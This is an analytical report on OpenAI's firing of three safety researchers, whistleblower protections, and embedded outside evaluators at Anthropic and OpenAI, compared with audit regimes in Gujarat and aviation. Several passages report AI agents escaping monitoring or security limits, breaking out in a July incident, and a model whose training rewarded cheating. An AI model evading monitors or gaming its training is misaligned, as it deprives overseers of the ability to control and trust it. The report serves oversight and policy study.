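Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work, had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by mistake in September. She says she reported this immediately and did not share the message's contents. All three researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

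OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem.

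OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

Both sides agree that the researchers talked to outsiders and that OpenAI did not fire them simply for using Signal. They disagree about whether any secrets got out and about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, its evidence, or a description of the wider breach. The researchers' account of what OpenAI told them in private is uncorroborated, but the company did not dispute in its statement their claim that they received no written reasons.

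The researchers' use of disappearing messages proves little if, as Korbak says, it is "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. But without a record of the messages, the researchers can't show that they sent nothing secret, and a company could reasonably require its staff to keep a record of what they tell an outside investigator. OpenAI therefore has a better public case that the researchers used the wrong channel than that they leaked anything.

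OpenAI's tolerance of other critics is some evidence in its favour. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. Korbak and Balesni had both publicly criticised OpenAI or its industry while they still worked there. Evidently, OpenAI did not dismiss people for disagreement alone. But both men say OpenAI told them they were dismissed for working closely with outsiders, and its tolerance of critics does not answer that charge. OpenAI could also have found a real breach and punished it more severely because the people responsible had been troublesome.

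OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details from the public. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, and describing a leaked secret could spread it further. Neither reason would stop the company from telling the researchers themselves what they had done, although fear of a lawsuit might.

### What has emerged since

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

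Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If the report is right, staff knew about the weakness before the breach, and the published investigations did not connect it to their warnings.

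The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull away from METR. So far that has not happened. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which by then employed Greenblatt. This counts in OpenAI's favour, although the company had already made a public promise that would have been embarrassing to break.

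### Candour and secrecy

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is true, because employees know that three people lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders and cannot learn from the public explanation what to avoid. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

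To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that ten employees know about a serious fault, and that each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that the assessor hears about it is then:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

If fear lowers each employee's chance of reporting a fault to 5%, the assessor's chance of learning about it falls to about 40%. If only two employees know about the fault, the assessor's chance falls from 51% to about 10%. Fear therefore does the most damage when few people know about a problem, as may well be true of a secret model design.

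But OpenAI has good reason to fear leaks and spying. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. No court has yet ruled on the charge. The article also reports that employees had warned for years that too many people could see technical details of projects they did not work on. A company that fears leaks from its own employees will hesitate to share secrets with outsiders.

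The secret in this dispute was also the subject of the safety concern. A design that makes a model more capable but harder to monitor could be very valuable to a competitor. Pachocki also worried that reports about such designs might start a race to build models that nobody can monitor, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep quiet. But outsiders cannot judge the danger of a design they know nothing about, so employees need to be able to show it to them in confidence and to know in advance that they are allowed to.

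OpenAI could fix part of this problem without reopening the three cases by publishing rules on which subjects staff may discuss with an assessor, which channels they must use, and who can approve an exception. Such rules would also protect secrets better, because an employee who broke them could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

### Non-disparagement terms and "A Right to Warn"

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also sent the board a memo about the danger of espionage, and he says human resources formally warned him for it, Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. Unlike the researchers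 in 2026, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for.

The following month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

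In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to allow open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public if no adequate reporting process existed.

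OpenAI responded by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Later that summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI about its whistleblower channels and whether it let independent experts test its systems before release.

Dropping the non-disparagement terms was an improvement. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 publicly criticised it about a week later, which the old terms could have made very expensive. But the 2024 letter had requested a protected way for current employees to raise concerns with an independent organisation, and being able to speak out after leaving does not replace that.

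### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, has also protected some of their employees since January 2026. As enacted, its whistleblower section covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed probably qualified, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, might not have.

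A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent her from doing so, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

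A private evaluator such as METR is not on the list of recipients. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. An unlimited right to make such disclosures would let an employee give trade secrets to anyone who had set up a safety group.

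That objection is weaker when the company has invited the assessor in and bound it to confidentiality. A law could protect truthful answers to such an assessor on the subjects the company had agreed to let it review, without protecting disclosures to anyone else. Such a law would have covered at least part of Korbak's work with METR.

SB 53 might still help the researchers if their account is right, because they also raised concerns inside OpenAI. If Korbak could show that a protected internal report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees when an employer has mixed motives. It would be harder for him to show that a warning about model designs described a specific and substantial danger. The employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring before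 the Hugging Face breach could face the same difficulty, since the breach fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

An employee takes less legal risk by going to California's attorney general than to METR. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and AI risks. His office can demand documents that METR can only request, but it would probably need technical help to interpret them.

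Senator Chuck Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would give federal protection to reports made to federal agencies, to Congress or inside the company, but would not cover private evaluators. It does not appear to have become law.

Congress could also weaken the state protection. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Even if such a bill left SB 53's whistleblower section unchanged, employees would have fewer state rules whose violation they could safely report.

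## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation but have nearly as much access as an employee. An employee who is afraid to take a warning outside the company might still give it to an evaluator working there.

The idea came from a September essay in which Amodei called on every frontier developer to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. He wanted the evaluators to report incidents, assess whether models were aligned and check that companies kept their safety commitments. Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI the day the essay appeared.

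### What a test of the finished model misses

A tester who receives a model shortly before release can learn what it does, but usually not how it came to behave that way, what the company has already used it for, or who decided that its results were good enough. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and speak directly to staff.

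All of this would have been useful before the Hugging Face breach. A pre-release test would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, or revealed that its training had rewarded cheating. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could also have questioned the decision on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue, although the company's responders knew the same facts and missed their significance.

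An embedded team can also search for problems that nobody has reported, such as the three intrusions Anthropic overlooked in its own records. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach received some transcripts only on their third visit, but with an employee's login they might have found them on their first.

### The contracts

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test Claude and its safeguards and assess Claude's alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture promised a "dedicated team" without giving its size, and Anthropic said many details were still unsettled.

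On 15 October Anthropic described three tiers of outside access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier, which adds access close to an employee's. Six METR employees have office space and company computers at Anthropic, and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors.

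SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. SecureBio's published policy does not let developers hide unfavourable findings, which is hard to reconcile with a contract that requires Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may intend to withhold approval only to protect secrets, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

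OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test the company's monitoring separately. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help find and fix faults during training.

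| Assessor and host | Selection and payment | People and time | Access | Staff interviews | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | Team size unclear; five-year investment | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled in September | Promised | Unsettled in September |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee | 6 people; end date unclear | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions | No veto; redactions only in set categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
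| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; METR takes no fee | Unclear | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; payment unclear | 6 people for 4 months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material |
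| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; payment unclear | Unclear | Pre-approved models and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses; payment unclear | Unclear | Models' inner workings during training | Unclear | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team. A company has good reason to screen people before showing them its secrets, but this power would also let it turn away a researcher who had criticised it.

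These contracts allow much more work than earlier ones. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will work about 500 days in total. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent at most 18 working days between them at OpenAI's offices.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they do not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators.

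### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

Amodei wrote in his essay that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two unnamed people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

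The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One source told Reuters that the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. This confirmed part of the story. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

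OpenAI had not followed that practice in a trial that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

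### METR's right to dispute redactions

METR's terms at Anthropic are far better than those of the summer trial or of its first work for AI companies, when it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The confidentiality agreements for that early work gave METR no right to tell outsiders what it had found, as it acknowledged in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*. Anthropic now has no veto over METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require cuts only in what it calls narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut.

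A veto would let Anthropic stop METR from saying that a model was dangerous, whereas redactions would only let it remove some of the evidence. Readers would then have to trust METR about the missing evidence, but they would at least know that METR was worried. METR's right to dispute redactions also discourages Anthropic from making unjustified ones, because a complaint might attract more attention than the redacted passage would have.

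The protection depends on how broad the categories are. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. If the categories cover those subjects broadly, Anthropic could remove much of the kind of evidence it cut from METR's November report under a separate agreement.

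METR also lacks routine access to the architecture (the basic internal design) of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. If Anthropic adopted the kind of hard-to-monitor design that worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed, METR might notice the effects in its tests but would need Anthropic's approval to study the cause.

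### Apollo's rule for what employees say

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo said it can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

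Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check. Apollo can look for proof in the records it can access, or ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If neither works, Apollo cannot publish her statement, even if it believes her.

The rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team, and a false accusation in an independent report would be hard to take back. A formal attestation also makes OpenAI accountable for a statement it could otherwise dismiss as one employee's opinion.

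However, the rule lets OpenAI influence which employee statements the public hears. Suppose employees make ten reassuring statements and ten damaging ones, all true. If OpenAI attests to nine of the reassuring statements and four of the damaging ones, and Apollo finds its own evidence for two more of the damaging ones, Apollo can publish nine reassuring statements and six damaging ones. Then 60% of the published statements are reassuring, compared with 50% of all the statements employees made.

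Readers could partly correct for this if Apollo told them how often OpenAI had refused, but not for statements that employees never made. A request for attestation may reveal to OpenAI that somebody talked, and if only a few pre-approved people know about a problem, it could probably guess who. After the dismissals in October, an employee might reasonably decide not to mention the skipped check.

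### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Critics soon complained that OpenAI's agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" on those terms, she said (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

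Slack messages would be especially useful for studying how the company makes decisions, because they may show who objected and what answer they received, whereas official documents record what a team decided. The messages also contain personal remarks and secrets about unrelated projects, so a company could reasonably limit evaluators to certain channels, but OpenAI has not allowed even this limited access.

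METR's first assessment covers a single training run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run. If agents in another project broke out as agents did in July, the assessment would not necessarily cover that incident.

Apollo has a wider brief that includes internal use. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. These claims support one another, since a model that passed every test might still have misbehaved during internal use. But much of the evidence about training and internal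 use is in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to interview employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

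A company can sensibly start with a trial before it gives outsiders full access. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI had detailed examples to follow. On 14 October, METR published a proposal for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions, and Anthropic announced its broader terms the next day.

OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is backing away from it, but hopes the trial will lead to something better. He is right that the agreements do not fulfil the pledge, though they give outsiders much more than they had a year earlier.

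### First results

The new contracts have produced few public results so far, but evaluators with this kind of access found flaws in both companies' safeguards during earlier trials. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In the summer trial at OpenAI, evaluators also found ways for agents to escape monitoring or security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

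These trials are good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find technical faults that a developer's staff have missed, but weaker evidence that the companies would tolerate a finding that hurt their business. A developer has good reason to want to know about a hole in its monitoring, and can patch it without losing customers. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

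METR is also investigating Anthropic's intrusions into outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Apollo started its four months when OpenAI announced the agreement, it will finish around mid-March 2027.

### Accenture's and Goodfire's business interests

On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators who were not owned or governed by a frontier company, did no other significant business with one, and were not paid based on their findings. By early October more than 200 people had signed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

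Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that it was forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Faculty concluded that Claude was unsafe, that finding would damage the reputation of a product that its parent company, Accenture, earns money by installing.

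Anthropic's payments for the evaluation are probably a smaller problem. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that contract, but the managers responsible for it might feel that they couldn't.

Accenture also has somewhat less reason to favour Claude in particular, because it could sell a customer ChatGPT instead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. But Accenture would lose business if customers became afraid of AI in general. It therefore has a much stronger interest in finding faults that a developer can fix than in finding that nobody knows how to make such models safe.

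Anthropic says that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that pooled or government money should eventually pay for evaluation. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that, for now, non-profits such as METR have to fund their own work. METR would refuse a fee anyway, but the arrangement gives the most secure funding to Accenture, the assessor with the largest commercial conflict of interest.

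Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't reassure the public as much as an assessment written for the public would.

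### METR's ties to the companies

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That rule, as AFP describes it, does not mention investors or ordinary employees, so it only partly answers him. Sacks, a venture capitalist who has accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, has his own reasons to distrust an evaluator that reports alarming findings.

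Some of the ties between evaluators and developers are easy to find. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. People also move from evaluators to developers, as Mikita Balesni did when he left Apollo for OpenAI.

Such ties could bias METR towards leniency if its staff wanted to help friends or hoped to work at Anthropic. They could also bias it towards alarm, since many people in these circles began working on AI because they worried about catastrophe. Sharing an office adds to the risk of leniency, because an evaluator who has eaten lunch for months with the people who built a safeguard may find it harder to write that the safeguard does not work.

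METR's team at Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. These restrictions protect Anthropic's secrets more than METR's independence, and they leave fewer colleagues able to check the team's reasoning. METR also uses free model access and tokens from developers for its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so a developer could hurt METR by withdrawing them, even if it had never paid METR.

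METR's best defence is its record of criticising Anthropic's risk reports, including in a review it published two weeks before the company's stock-market listing.

Choosing evaluators with no connection to the industry would be a hard way to avoid such ties, because so few people can do the work. If five developers each hosted three teams of six, they would need 90 evaluators from a field of a few hundred specialists. A ban on working at two developers at once would worsen the shortage and prevent evaluators from noticing when one company skips a precaution that another takes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, though there are currently not many more to choose from.

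### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners there to catch problems before they affect the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The most important difference is legal power. Examiners of American national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR has only the access that Anthropic agrees to give it. If it found an unacceptable risk, it could tell Anthropic's leaders and then the public, but it could not delay a release.

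Bank examiners are also far more numerous. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who used the comparison to criticise Anthropic, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some unread. AI agents can do part of the reading, but METR's agents made serious mistakes when they analysed the Hugging Face transcripts. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than none.

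Bank examiners are also funded differently, through compulsory fees that national banks pay to their regulator, so a bank cannot save money by dismissing an examiner whose findings it dislikes. This resembles the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants. A bank's senior examiner also generally has to wait a year before taking a job there. A similar rule for evaluators would be an inexpensive safeguard against their judgment being swayed by the hope of a well-paid job at the company under review, although it might discourage some experts from becoming evaluators.

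METR can publish what it finds, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. American regulators keep bank examination reports confidential, and banks may not release them either. Examiners can still be effective because their agencies can act on what they find. METR's influence comes mainly from publicity, so each redaction weakens it more than secrecy weakens an examiner.

Even real bank examiners often fail. In 2012 one American regulator had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the regulator. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve later criticised them for not acting forcefully enough.

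The comparison suggests that embedding evaluators helps find problems, but gives little reason to expect that six evaluators without legal powers would be enough. Government examiners missed a huge loss at a bank they had a legal right to inspect, and failed to prevent a collapse even after identifying many of the problems. METR's team may understand AI better than those examiners understood credit trading, but Anthropic can decline its requests and ignore its advice.

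## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check: evidence from other industries

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of their embedded evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture for its work. Too few AI assessments exist to measure how much such arrangements distort the findings. But factories, aircraft makers and drug companies have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and economists in India ran an experiment to measure the effect.

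### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and waste water. The firm then reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

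The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

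*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, followed the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the rest stayed under the old rules.

Each plant in the reformed group had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

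Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants there exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. In a narrow band just below the limit were 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers'. If the plants had been cutting pollution just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there.

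Counting all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%. The study's estimates can also be used to calculate how much a passing reading was worth, if we assume that auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit:

| | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
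| Readings reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a passing reading really exceeded the limit | 34% | 8% |

Under the old rules, 44% of all readings exceeded the limit, and 34% of those that auditors passed still did. Under the reform, about 38% of all readings exceeded the limit, but only 8% of those that auditors passed did.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the reformed group. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms. This suggests that finding AI evaluators of good character is not enough if the terms of their work reward leniency.

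### Why the plants cleaned up, and what caused the change

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

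The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

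The experiment does not show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors work, despite the repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, a plant could have bribed an auditor it had not chosen, and auditors could have collected the higher fee without doing more work.

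Weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Auditors in the reformed group reported noticeably more pollution as soon as these payments began. But the payments began for all of them at once, so something else that changed at the start of the second year might have contributed.

The incentive to please the client carries over to AI, because a developer can refuse an evaluator access to its next model, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports to small factories, and few people outside the regulator would have read them. METR and UK AISI publish under their own names and would lose much of their influence if somebody caught them inventing results.

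Repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI, because the engineers in Gujarat had standard procedures and a legal limit to compare their results with, and AI assessors often lack both. Even GPT-6 Astra's virology score depended on how assessors counted refusals. But AI is easier to check in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and a second assessor can repeat the first one's tests on it, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week.

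More honest AI assessments may also change little if nobody penalises a bad result. Gujarat's regulator could already cut off a plant's electricity, and the reform gave it better information about when to do so.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do part of the regulator's work, whereas the auditors in Gujarat at least worked for a separate company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer like Boeing set up a unit of employees who can approve designs on the agency's behalf. The company pays them, but the FAA supervises the unit and can keep decisions for itself. This way, the FAA gets help from engineers who know the aircraft well and whom it could not afford to hire.

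The FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the plane was the 12th derivative of the 737, so Boeing needed only an amendment to an existing certificate. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

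During development, Boeing had made the MCAS software much more powerful, allowing it to act at low speeds and move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

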